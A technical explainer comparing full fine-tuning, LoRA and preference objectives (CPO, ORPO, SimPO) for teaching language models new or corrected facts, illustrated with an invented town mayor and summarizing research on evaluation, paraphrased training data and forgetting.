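# Teaching language models new and corrected facts: full fine-tuning, LoRA, CPO, ORPO and SimPO compared

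## What it means for a model to learn or correct a fact

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights, which pretraining adjusts to improve the model's predictions on a very large body of documents. The weights come to store facts as a by-product. A pretrained model can name the capital of Peru without being given a document to consult, because the answer appears in many of its training documents. Those documents end at a cut-off date, and the weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further.

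Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning, and it involves two choices. The first is which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small correction that is added to them. The second is the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the loss falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. CPO, ORPO and SimPO are preference objectives, which use pairs of answers to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Any of these losses can be used with either full fine-tuning or LoRA.

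The example used throughout is invented. Ada Brook was mayor of Norvale until January 2026, when Ivo Marchetti took over. A model with a 2025 training cut-off answers "Who is the mayor of Norvale?" with "Ada Brook". The aim is to make it answer "Ivo Marchetti".

### Answers as probabilities

Before a model processes a name or any other text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives the length of an English token as about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Suppose the tokenizer cuts the old answer into two tokens, "Ada" and "Brook", and the new one into three, "Ivo", "March" and "etti".

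At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

In this notation, x is the question, y is the answer, y_i is its i-th token, and y_{<i} is the tokens before that one. Suppose the untrained model gives "Ada" a probability of 0.8, and "Brook" a probability of 0.9 after "Ada". The old answer then has probability 0.72. If "Ivo" gets 0.02, "March" gets 0.3 after "Ivo", and "etti" gets 0.9 after both, the new answer has probability 0.0054. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, state that the goal of a single edit is to make the new answer more probable than the original one. This goal is modest, because a third answer, such as "I don't know", could still be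 more probable than both.

Practitioners take logarithms to turn a product of many small numbers into a sum, which is easier to work with. The log-probability of "Ada Brook" is about −0.33 and that of "Ivo Marchetti" about −5.22, where values closer to zero are more probable. Each extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to score lower. Dividing each sum by its number of tokens gives averages of −0.16 and −1.74. The choice between sum and average in a loss matters when the two answers differ in length, as they do here.

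The usual loss is cross-entropy, which compares the model's probabilities with a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the correct next token. The terms for all other tokens are zero, so the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct token (Vassar College, 2025). The three tokens of "Ivo Marchetti" contribute 3.91, 1.20 and 0.11. Most of the loss comes from the first token because the rest of the name is partly predictable after "Ivo". Training calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the total, takes a small step, and repeats.

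### Adding, correcting and replacing

"Updating a model's knowledge" can mean three jobs. An engineer may add a fact that was absent from the model's training data, such as Norvale's creation of the post of harbour master in 2026, so there is no existing answer to displace. An engineer may correct an error, such as the model naming as mayor a Carl Brook who never held the office. Or an engineer may replace a fact that was true until a certain date, as in Ada Brook's case.

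The first practical difference between correcting a fact and learning a new one is that a correction has an old answer to train against. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) use preference pairs in which the rejected answers for newly created people and places are needless refusals and invented answers. For people and places that existed before the update, the rejected answers also include the outdated one.

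Correcting an error and replacing an outdated fact differ in what should happen to the old answer. The model no longer needs "Carl Brook", which was an error. But "Ada Brook" is still the right answer to "Who was mayor of Norvale in 2024?", and a model trained hard against that name may now get the question wrong. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, ask that an updated model retain both facts and give the new one when a question explicitly or implicitly calls for the latest information. They distinguish this from knowledge editing that overwrites the old fact. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, similarly note that people who learned Pluto was no longer a planet did not forget that it had once counted as one.

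The jobs also differ in difficulty. *EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts facts into stable, evolved (changed since a model's cut-off date) and uncharted (new since that date). Without documents, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered 31.6% of direct questions about stable facts, 10.8% about uncharted ones and 7.0% about evolved ones. On the evolved facts, a score that credited outdated answers was 24.6%, so many of its failures were outdated answers rather than missing ones. Clemente and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needed twice as many epochs (passes through the training data) to teach facts that contradicted earlier ones as to teach entirely new facts. Their models, from the GPT-2 and GPT-J families, are old and small by current standards, so I would not rely on the exact ratio.

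Many test sets teach the model something false, because a falsehood is certain to be new to it, so they don't exactly match any of these three jobs. One item used by Jung and colleagues teaches that jazz was created in Indonesia. Such edits conflict with much else that the model has learned. Zheng and colleagues give the example of moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, which leaves questions about the European football championship without a sensible answer. After they fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on counterfactual edits to very well-documented facts, it answered only 17.9% of questions about related facts. A new mayor of Norvale contradicts far less of what the model has learned, so results on counterfactual edits probably overstate the difficulty of an ordinary replacement.

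### Five criteria for an update

The criteria come mostly from research on model editing, which updates single facts through small, targeted changes to the weights, but they apply just as well to fine-tuning.

| Criterion | What it requires | Test question | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The new answer to the trained prompt | Who is the mayor of Norvale? | Ivo Marchetti |
| Generalization | The new answer to a rephrasing | Norvale's town council has which mayor at its head? | Ivo Marchetti |
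| Locality | No change to unrelated answers | Who painted *The Night Watch*? | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | Correct reasoning from the new fact | In which city was the mayor of Norvale born? | Marchetti's birthplace |
| General capability | Broad skills intact | Describe a river in two sentences without the word "water". | Any text that obeys |

Terminology varies among researchers. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) groups reliability and generalization as "edit success" and notes that some call locality "specificity".

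Portability is the newest of the four editing criteria and the hardest to pass. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it because rephrased questions alone were too easy a test. Jung and colleagues applied a long run of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, an editing method designed to spare existing knowledge. The edited model gave the new answer to 60.4% of the trained prompts and 51.4% of the rephrasings, but correctly answered only 7.9% of the questions that used the new fact as one step in a chain of reasoning. Li and Goyal note that a model can likewise memorize that H&M has left Russia and still recommend its Moscow branch. A wrong answer may mean that the model didn't use the new fact, or that it never learned the other fact the question requires. If it never learned where Marchetti was born, training it on the fact that Marchetti is mayor won't help it answer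 where the mayor was born.

The common test of locality compares the edited model's answer with a reference answer from a dataset, but the model may have disagreed with the dataset before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any editing, on 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used question set. Its answers agreed with the reference on about 33% of them. They propose measuring how much the edit changes the model's output, which is why the expected answer in the table is whatever the model answered before.

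### Supplied tokens and free generation

During training the whole correct answer is available, so the model can predict each token from the correct earlier tokens. This is called teacher forcing, and Raschka explains in *Next token prediction* that it lets the model score every position in one pass. Testing the same way is a problem because in free generation each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a wrong first token leads to errors in the rest of the answer.

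The untrained model can score 67% on a fact it has not learned. When the target is "Ivo Marchetti", its most probable first token is "Ada", and without the test's input it would write "Ada Brook". The test marks the first token wrong but supplies "Ivo" before the model predicts the second. If "March" is then the most probable token, the model gets it right, and then "etti" as well, which makes two tokens out of three.

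Liu and colleagues give the example of "Massachusetts", after which "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question. On the ZsRE questions where Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not have the reference answer, it still predicted 37.6% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens.

It is harder to say how much this inflates published results, because tests that supply tokens are usually easier in other ways too. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models, one edit at a time. On ordinary question-answering datasets, average reliability was 95.6% under the customary test and 38.9% under a realistic one. The tests differed in the wording around the question, the supplied tokens, the point at which the output stopped, and the scoring rule.

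Yang and colleagues then varied these one by one on Llama-3-8B. For FT-M, the fine-tuning method among the six, removing the supplied tokens did not lower reliability when the prompt was the bare trained question, but reliability fell from 93.7% to 80.0% when a task instruction preceded the question. The stopping point mattered more. The usual test cuts the output at the length of the correct answer. When the model had to stop by itself, FT-M's score fell from 75.1% to 52.8% with the instruction and from 100% to 20.2% without it. Edited models often gave the right name and then repeated it or added something false.

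Free-generation scores can depend on how a test prompts the model and which outputs it accepts. Jung and colleagues report that AlphaEdit's reliability fell from 91.2% under teacher forcing to 60.4% in free generation, but their free-generation test also put the question into a chat format, which may explain part of the drop. The test accepts any output of up to 16 tokens that contains the target answer, so "Ivo Marchetti Ivo Marchetti" would pass if the target were "Ivo Marchetti".

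### Storage and elicitation

A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights, because a model can encode a fact (storage) without producing it when someone asks (elicitation). Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) test this distinction without access to the weights in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They count a fact as encoded if the model reproduces it in more than half of its gradable responses in at least one setting close to the original text, such as the Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. They count it as known only if the model also answers correctly more than half the time on each of four questions about it, two that ask for the answer in the original direction and two that reverse it.

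By this standard, a model that completes a news report on the Norvale election with "Ivo Marchetti", but answers the bare question with "Ada Brook", has stored the new fact but fails to recall it. This gap is common even for facts from pretraining. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the test facts, yet could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. The test measures storage through the model's outputs, so a fact that neither of its two prompts elicits would count as absent even if the weights contained some trace of it.

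### Why not supply the document?

An engineer could leave the weights unchanged and add a news report about Norvale to the prompt with the question. For direct questions, this usually works better than training. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 10.3% on direct questions about evolved facts with the best training recipe and 49.0% with retrieval, in which a search system finds passages and adds them to the prompt.

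The argument for training is that retrieval has weaknesses. Retrieval depends on finding the right passage, adds time, and takes up room in the prompt. It also helps less when an answer requires several facts. On such questions about evolved facts, retrieval scored 17.9% and the best training recipe 18.2%. Zheng and colleagues found that facts placed in the prompt gave 90.9% accuracy on direct questions about invented future events but 32.7% on questions about the events' consequences. The old answer in the weights can also interfere with the model's use of the document. When Tang and colleagues gave the model a sentence containing the correct answer, it correctly answered 86.9% of direct questions about stable facts and 75.2% about evolved ones.

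Training does not guarantee these advantages. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, LoRA and single-layer fine-tuning reached only 12.0%, while their own recipe, which combined synthetic news articles with preference pairs, reached 73.7% on LLaMA-3.1-8B. That model was still weak on exact figures, such as a typhoon's wind speed, but adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed this weakness.

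## Supervised fine-tuning on the new answer

Supervised fine-tuning needs only the question and the new answer, so the training data need not mention the old answer, Ada Brook. The old answer still becomes less likely, because the probabilities at each position must add up to one. The loss function determines how much its probability falls and in which contexts.

### The loss and its gradient

At each position the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

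$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_k is the logit of token k and p_k is its probability. If c is the correct token, the loss at this position is

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises with each logit. The first term contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others, and the second contributes p_k for every token:

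$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} p_k - 1 & \text{if } k = c \\ p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gradient descent raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_c and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

In an example with rounder numbers than before, the model gives "Ada" a probability of 0.6 and "Ivo" 0.1 at the first token of the answer, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.3. The table shows the push on each logit and the probabilities after three steps, if each step changed the logits by exactly the size of the push.

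| Token | Probability at the start | First push on the logit | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo | 0.10 | +0.9 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Ada | 0.60 | −0.6 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| All others | 0.30 | −0.3 in total | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Two thirds of the downward push falls on "Ada", although nothing in the training marks it as the outdated answer. Supervised training pushes a wrong token down harder the more probable it is, so it pushes hardest on the answer the model was most likely to give. The other tokens gain a little probability in the first step. Each is so improbable that its logit hardly moves, so together they pick up part of the probability that "Ada" loses.

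Real training changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the weights, so actual steps are smaller and less regular than these.

### Where the push stops

The push fades as the new answer's probability approaches 1. Once "Ivo" has a probability of 0.99, the upward push on it is 0.01, and the downward pushes on all the wrong tokens also total 0.01. Further training then barely lowers "Ada", which may still be the second most probable token. The preference objectives add a separate push against a specified wrong answer, and that push may not fade at the same point.

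The push also acts only at the positions that occur in the training data. With teacher forcing, the model receives "Ivo" before it predicts the second token, so training never computes a loss for what follows "Ada". If a changed prompt or unlucky sampling leads the model to begin with "Ada", nothing in the loss has made "Brook" less likely to follow.

The model computes separate logits for each prompt, so the loss on the trained question doesn't require the answer to other wordings to change. The answer to "Norvale's town council has which mayor at its head?" will probably change anyway, because that prompt shares most of its processing with the trained question. The same sharing can also change answers that should stay the same, such as the mayor's name in 2024. Whether the new answer carries over to other wordings therefore depends heavily on the data.

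### Memorized questions

*FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how well commercial fine-tuning services could update three GPT models from OpenAI and two Gemini models from Google. The training questions covered news from September 2024, invented people, changed medical guidelines, and renamed classes and functions in a software library. After 30 epochs, the GPT models reproduced the trained answers about news and invented people almost perfectly. The Gemini models reproduced even these answers poorly.

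When the questions changed, accuracy averaged 37% on new facts and 19% on updated ones. These averages include the Gemini models, so they understate what the GPT models learned. GPT-4o mini did especially well on reworded news questions. But all five models did poorly on simple inferences. For example, after learning that an invented person weighed 189 pounds, a model might be asked whether that person weighed more than 150. On such questions, the largest gain from training was from 38% to 45%. No model improved on questions that compared two invented people.

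Another test kept the wording of a news question but moved the year into the future, so the models should have declined to answer. All of them did poorly, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting, or fitting the training examples too closely. An overfitted model might name Marchetti as the mayor of Norvale in 2040.

The models are now old, and OpenAI did not disclose whether its service changed all the weights or used a method such as LoRA. But the gap between trained and altered questions persists in newer models, and later researchers have mostly tried to close it by changing the training data.

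### Paraphrases, retellings and repetition

The obvious change is to state the fact in more ways. In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) trained three models of about seven billion weights each on Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023. They then tested the models on 910 four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

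| Model | No training | Original text | Text with ten paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% |

Training on the original text alone slightly improved the accuracy of two models but lowered Llama 2's to below chance. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. This may be because each paraphrase adds another context in which the gradient raises the answer's probability, and the model can fit all these contexts more easily by linking the answer to the subject than to one string of words.

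*Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Mecklenburg et al., 2024) reports a similar finding for question-answer pairs about recent sporting results. Writing a set number of questions for each fact worked better than generating questions from a document up to a set number of tokens, because the token-based method can leave some facts with many questions and others with hardly any.

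Paraphrases also add text, so the amount of text, as well as its variety, could partly explain Ovadia and colleagues' result. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, separated the two by holding the number of tokens fixed. They trained OLMo-2 models, whose pretraining data are public, on different versions of 36 recent documents (computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports). One training set repeated the original text. Another cycled through the original and nine paraphrases. Others contained retellings as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page, either alone or mixed with the paraphrases.

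In a set-up that closely followed the model's original pretraining, the seven-billion-weight model scored as follows on multiple-choice questions:

| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings alone | 42.3% | 50.9% |

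Paraphrases added almost nothing to plain repetition here, but retellings helped, most of all with inference. The retellings contained the exact words of the correct answers less often than the originals did, so the gain did not come simply from showing the model the test answers. However, the model trained on retellings alone gave the documents' exact phrases a lower probability than the model trained on the repeated original, which is a reason to keep the original in the training data when wording matters. The benefit of retellings was small in a model of one billion weights and grew with model size.

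Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases help only when batches are small (a batch is the set of examples used in a single training step). Their documents contained complicated arguments, which give a writer far more to reword than a mayor's name does. The mayor of Norvale is probably closer to the simple biographical facts in earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, which Lee and colleagues cite. In that work, paraphrases raised memorization from 9.7% to 96.6%.

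Zheng and colleagues measured how much text a model needs to learn about an invented event. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B on news articles of roughly a thousand words each, covering 15 natural disasters. The model answered 44.8% of the test questions correctly with one article per disaster, 54.4% with three, 69.1% with five and 70.5% with six. More articles meant both more text and more variety, so the results do not show which of the two improved accuracy, but the gains had clearly slowed by the sixth article.

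### The format of the exercise

A fact can appear in a training example without being what the model has to predict. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, tested whether this matters. They collected 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and turned each into four exercises:

- answering a question about the fact
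- filling in a blank where the key information had stood
- translating the fact from French into English
- converting the fact into JSON, a structured data format

They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each exercise, then asked questions that shared no words with the training questions apart from necessary names. Average accuracy was 48% after question answering, 32% after filling in blanks, 20% after conversion to JSON and 17% after translation. Most of the models had scored between 5% and 10% before training. (The paper's abstract gives 48% for the "comprehension" exercises as a group, but its results section makes clear that the figure belongs to question answering.)

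Jan and colleagues attribute the difference to the depth of "cognitive engagement" that an exercise requires, but the gradient suggests a simpler explanation. In the translation exercise, the French sentence in the prompt already contains "Ivo Marchetti". A model that can translate will give "Ivo" a high probability before it has learned anything about Norvale, so 1 − p_c is small and the gradient does little to store the fact in the weights. The same is true of the conversion to JSON. A question or a fill-in-the-blank exercise omits the name from the prompt, so the model can lower its loss only by encoding the answer.

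Blanks did not work as well as questions, although this explanation suggests they should have. This is probably because the test consisted of questions, so the models trained on questions had also practised its format. Without a test in another format, it is hard to say how much of the 48% reflects better storage and how much easier elicitation.

Training on question-answer pairs also transferred poorly to questions that required the model to use a fact. Across the five models in the main comparison, accuracy averaged 53% on direct questions and 24% on these broader ones. Direct recall improved with model size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 38% accuracy at 1.5 billion weights to 72% at 72 billion.

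### Documents or question-answer pairs

Supervised fine-tuning usually applies its loss only to the answer, while continued pretraining applies the same loss to every token of a plain document. Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two in their work on ParallelEvents, a benchmark of simulated future events.

The benchmark describes 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, so no model can have read about them. They include storms, a football World Cup, an election and the founding of new cities. Language models drafted the events, and human annotators checked that they were consistent, with no two disasters striking the same place at the same time and no errors in tournament brackets. Some questions ask for a single fact, multi-hop questions chain about three facts, and causal questions ask about an event's consequences.

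Zheng and colleagues' own training recipe, SYNAPSE, has three stages. First, GPT-4.1 writes news articles about each event in different styles and from different points of view, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token. Next, the model trains on preference pairs with DPO, the objective from which CPO, ORPO and SimPO descend, plus a small supervised term on the chosen answer. Many of the chosen answers include written-out reasoning. In 40% of the pairs, nobody could answer the question from the facts, and the chosen response is to decline. Finally, the model trains on general-purpose preference data to restore broader skills.

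SYNAPSE as a whole is therefore more than supervised fine-tuning, but Zheng and colleagues also ran its parts separately, teaching LLaMA-3.1-8B 150 facts:

| Training | Single facts | Multi-hop | Causal | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 80.3% | 42.6% | 84.0% | 70.5% |
| Chosen answers only (supervised) | 81.6% | 24.8% | 81.0% | 65.2% |
| Preference pairs only | 87.5% | 30.7% | 85.0% | 70.5% |
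| Articles, then preference pairs | 91.4% | 54.5% | 96.0% | 82.2% |
| The same, then general data | 95.4% | 61.4% | 95.0% | 85.6% |

Articles and supervised answers did about equally well on single facts. On multi-hop questions, articles scored 18 points higher, which is surprising because the supervised answers included worked examples of this kind of reasoning. The articles may have done better because an article mentions a storm, its path and the resulting floods within a few paragraphs, so predicting one fact trains the model to use the others. The test had only 353 questions, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

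Training on both documents and question-answer pairs beat training on either alone by a wide margin. This fits the distinction between storage and elicitation, if the documents did more to encode the facts and the question-answer training taught the model to produce them on request. But the experiment did not measure storage and elicitation separately, and the combined model also trained on more text.

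The weak supervised baselines elsewhere in the same work support only limited conclusions. In a larger experiment, Zheng and colleagues computed the loss on 500 of the question-answer pairs in the fine-tuning data and found that the average was 0.09 higher after supervised training than before. Supervised training works by lowering this loss, so the baseline had probably trained badly or on text in a different format. A better-tuned baseline might have narrowed the gap.

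SYNAPSE also needs a lot of text. For 1,536 facts it generated about 10.4 million tokens, or nearly 7,000 per fact. Generating the text took 51 hours, and training on it took 22.5 hours with two H100 processors. Accuracy fell from 85.6% with 150 facts to 73.7% with 542, but only to 72.5% with 1,536.

### Unknown facts and hallucination

An engineer who teaches a model new facts also needs to know how this affects its other answers. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with Google's PaLM 2-M. Before training, they sorted factual questions by how often the model answered them correctly. They then varied the share of training questions that it had never answered correctly.

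The model fitted these unknown facts much more slowly than the ones it already had some grasp of, partly because an unknown answer starts at a lower probability and so its loss has further to fall. As the model learned the unknown facts, it made more mistakes on questions it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that such training teaches a model to produce answers that are not supported by what it has already stored.

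They recommended stopping training early, before the model fits the unknown facts, or removing those facts from the data. Both remedies suit a company that wants to teach a model a format or a tone, but they don't help with updating, where the goal is to teach the model the unknown facts.

Later work has tried to teach the model when to decline. Before training, LLaMA-3.1-8B declined 82.9% of Zheng and colleagues' unanswerable questions, which asked about invented events outside the training data or details that the data never gave. After training only on the articles for 150 facts, it declined 1.4%. The full SYNAPSE method brought the rate back to 82.9%. Raising the share of unanswerable examples from 10% to 50% increased refusals by nearly 53 percentage points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about six points. Refusal examples address invented answers to new questions, but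 they do not directly address errors on facts that the model used to get right, which are a form of forgetting.

### Facts that stay unlearned

Models fail to learn some of the examples they are fine-tuned on. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo 2 models until the loss stopped falling, then tested them on their own training data. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question, ran it several times, and counted the example as unlearned if the model picked the right option in fewer than a fifth of the runs. By this measure, 15.3% of the examples across ten datasets were unlearned.

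Xue and colleagues trace the failures to five causes and give each one's share:

| Cause | Share of unlearned examples |
|---|---|
| The model lacks background knowledge | 18.7% |
| Later training overwrites earlier examples | 17.4% |
| Too little training on rare or complex examples | 14.6% |
| The training examples contradict one another | 14.1% |
| The example contradicts what the model learned in pretraining | 13.2% |

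The shares add up to 78%, and the paper does not account for the rest, so they are best read as rough estimates.

For an outdated fact, the contradictions matter most. If the model is very confident in "Ada Brook", training must raise the new answer's probability a long way, which fits the earlier finding by Clemente and colleagues that contradictory facts take more epochs to learn. Contradictions within the data are worse, because more training cannot resolve them. Suppose half of the training examples for the undated question name Brook, because they were collected in 2025, and half name Marchetti. The average push on "Ivo" is then 0.5 minus its probability, so it reaches zero at a probability of 0.5, where the loss is lowest and the model is split evenly between the two mayors. An engineer can avoid this by putting dates in the questions or by removing the old examples. Xue and colleagues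 instead removed examples that a stronger model judged wrong and put the remaining conflicting examples in separate batches, which raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points.

More repetition did little when the model lacked background knowledge. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, extending training from two epochs to ten increased the share of missing knowledge that the model learned from 65.3% to 66.8%. Continued pretraining before the fine-tuning raised it to 82.1%. For this pretraining, Xue and colleagues collected about twenty documents on each unfamiliar subject and mixed them with four times as much general text. The documents covered definitions and context but deliberately left out the content of the unlearned examples. Results on legal, technical and financial questions were similar. For Norvale, this would mean adding articles about Marchetti's career, party and election campaign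 to the training data, as well as more copies of the question.

These results seem to conflict with FineTuneBench, where 30 epochs were enough for near-perfect memorization. The most likely reason is scale, since Wu and colleagues taught at most 150 questions at a time and MedQA has nearly 13,000. The tests also differed, and a model that can reproduce a memorized answer may still choose wrongly when that answer appears among plausible alternatives. A model will probably memorize a few dozen corrections, so an engineer's effort is better spent on varied wordings and background documents.

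## Changing all the weights or a low-rank correction

The gradient determines how the model's answer should change, but many different changes to the weights would produce the same answer. LoRA trains a small correction to the weights, which takes much less memory than training all of them. An engineer with facts to teach needs to know whether the correction can store them, and whether it does less damage than full fine-tuning to everything else the model has learned.

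### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. At each position in the text, the model represents what it has processed so far as a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and multiplies it by one matrix after another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of such a matrix W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W instead and trained a second path beside it:

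$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx$$

Here x is the incoming vector and h is the outgoing one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns, where r is the rank of the correction. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to r numbers, and B expands these back to 4,096. The model multiplies the result by α/r and adds it to Wx.

At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. The row measures how well x matches one pattern, and the model adds the column in proportion to the match. Ideally, the match would be strong when the text asks for the mayor of Norvale and close to zero otherwise, and the column would push later layers towards "Ivo". Real models spread a fact over many matrices, but rank still limits how many independent patterns the update to each matrix can respond to. In full fine-tuning, plain gradient descent adds one row-and-column product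 to W for every token position it trains on, so the number of patterns can grow with the data until it reaches 4,096, while LoRA caps it at r.

B starts at zero and A at random values, so the correction is zero at first and training begins from the original model's behaviour. After training, the engineer can add the scaled product BA to W. W stays the same size, and the model needs no extra computation when used. The engineer can instead keep A and B in a separate file, called an adapter, and load it when needed.

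The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and researchers disagree about its best value. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) recommend α = 2r, which makes the factor α/r equal to 2 at every rank. In their programming experiments at rank 256, an α of 512 worked much better than 256 or 32. In the blog post *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab used α = 32 throughout, so the factor was 4 at rank 8 and 1/8 at rank 256, and could not improve on this. Both groups found that LoRA needs a learning rate (the size of each training step) about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same learning rate for both methods puts one of them at a disadvantage.

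For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains r × (4,096 + 4,096) weights:

| Training | Trained weights | Share of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 262,144 | 1.6% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

LoRA mainly saves memory, because the training software keeps extra running figures for every weight it trains, and LoRA trains fewer weights. Hu and colleagues used it to cut the memory for training GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Whether LoRA also speeds up training is less certain. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that it needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, but Biderman and colleagues found that it tended to train more slowly with standard software and a fixed batch size.

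### Two separate choices

CPO, ORPO and SimPO can each train either a LoRA adapter or all the weights, so LoRA is not an alternative to them. Hu and colleagues describe LoRA as "agnostic to training objective". The loss supplies a gradient, and LoRA restricts which parameters the gradient updates.

If ORPO with LoRA beats supervised full fine-tuning in an experiment, the cause could be the rejected answers, the frozen weights or a better-chosen learning rate. Separating these effects takes at least four runs, one for each combination of loss and set of trained weights. Similarly, LoRA's low score in the tests by Zheng and colleagues is poor evidence against LoRA, because their own recipe also differed in its data and loss.

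*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on a rank-4 adapter for a small Qwen model, changing only the training objective. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Some training questions were about secret two-digit codes that the model could not work out from the prompt. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the codes and GRPO stored none. For a code that appeared 64 times in the data, the model sampled 1,536 answers and at most ten were correct, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Preference pairs avoid this problem because the chosen answer is already written out.

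### An update from sixteen months of web pages

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, compared LoRA with full training on the same text and with the same loss, which isolates the effect of which weights are trained. They continued pretraining six open models from three families, with one to eight billion weights, on educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu. The pages came from crawls between March 2024 and June 2025, after the models' cut-off dates. For Gemma-3-1B, which has a later cut-off, the crawls began in August 2024. The main training set held 6 billion tokens of the highest-rated pages.

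The test, Daily Oracle, consists of true/false and multiple-choice questions that a program generates from each day's news. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each possible answer equal weight, so a model cannot do well by always answering "yes". Full training changed the scores as follows:

| Model | Events after the cut-off | Events before the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +0.09 | +0.06 |
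| Gemma-3-1B | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.01 | −0.01 |

When Öncel and colleagues retrained two of the models, scores moved by up to 0.015, so the smallest changes in the table may be noise. The researchers suggest that models with less pretraining text per weight have more room to learn. Llama-3.1-8B does not fit this pattern, and with six models the correlation is not statistically significant.

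The LoRA experiments used Gemma-3-1B and varied the rank, α and the learning rate. The table gives the average of the true/false and multiple-choice scores on events after the cut-off. The model scored 0.460 before fine-tuning and 0.520 after full fine-tuning at the best learning rate, 0.00003.

| Rank and α | Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, α = 32 | 0.510 | 0.520 | not tested |
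| Rank 32, α = 64 | 0.505 | 0.485 | not tested |
| Rank 128, α = 128 | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.485 |
| Rank 128, α = 256 | 0.515 | 0.530 | not tested |
| Rank 256, α = 256 | 0.515 | 0.535 | 0.530 |

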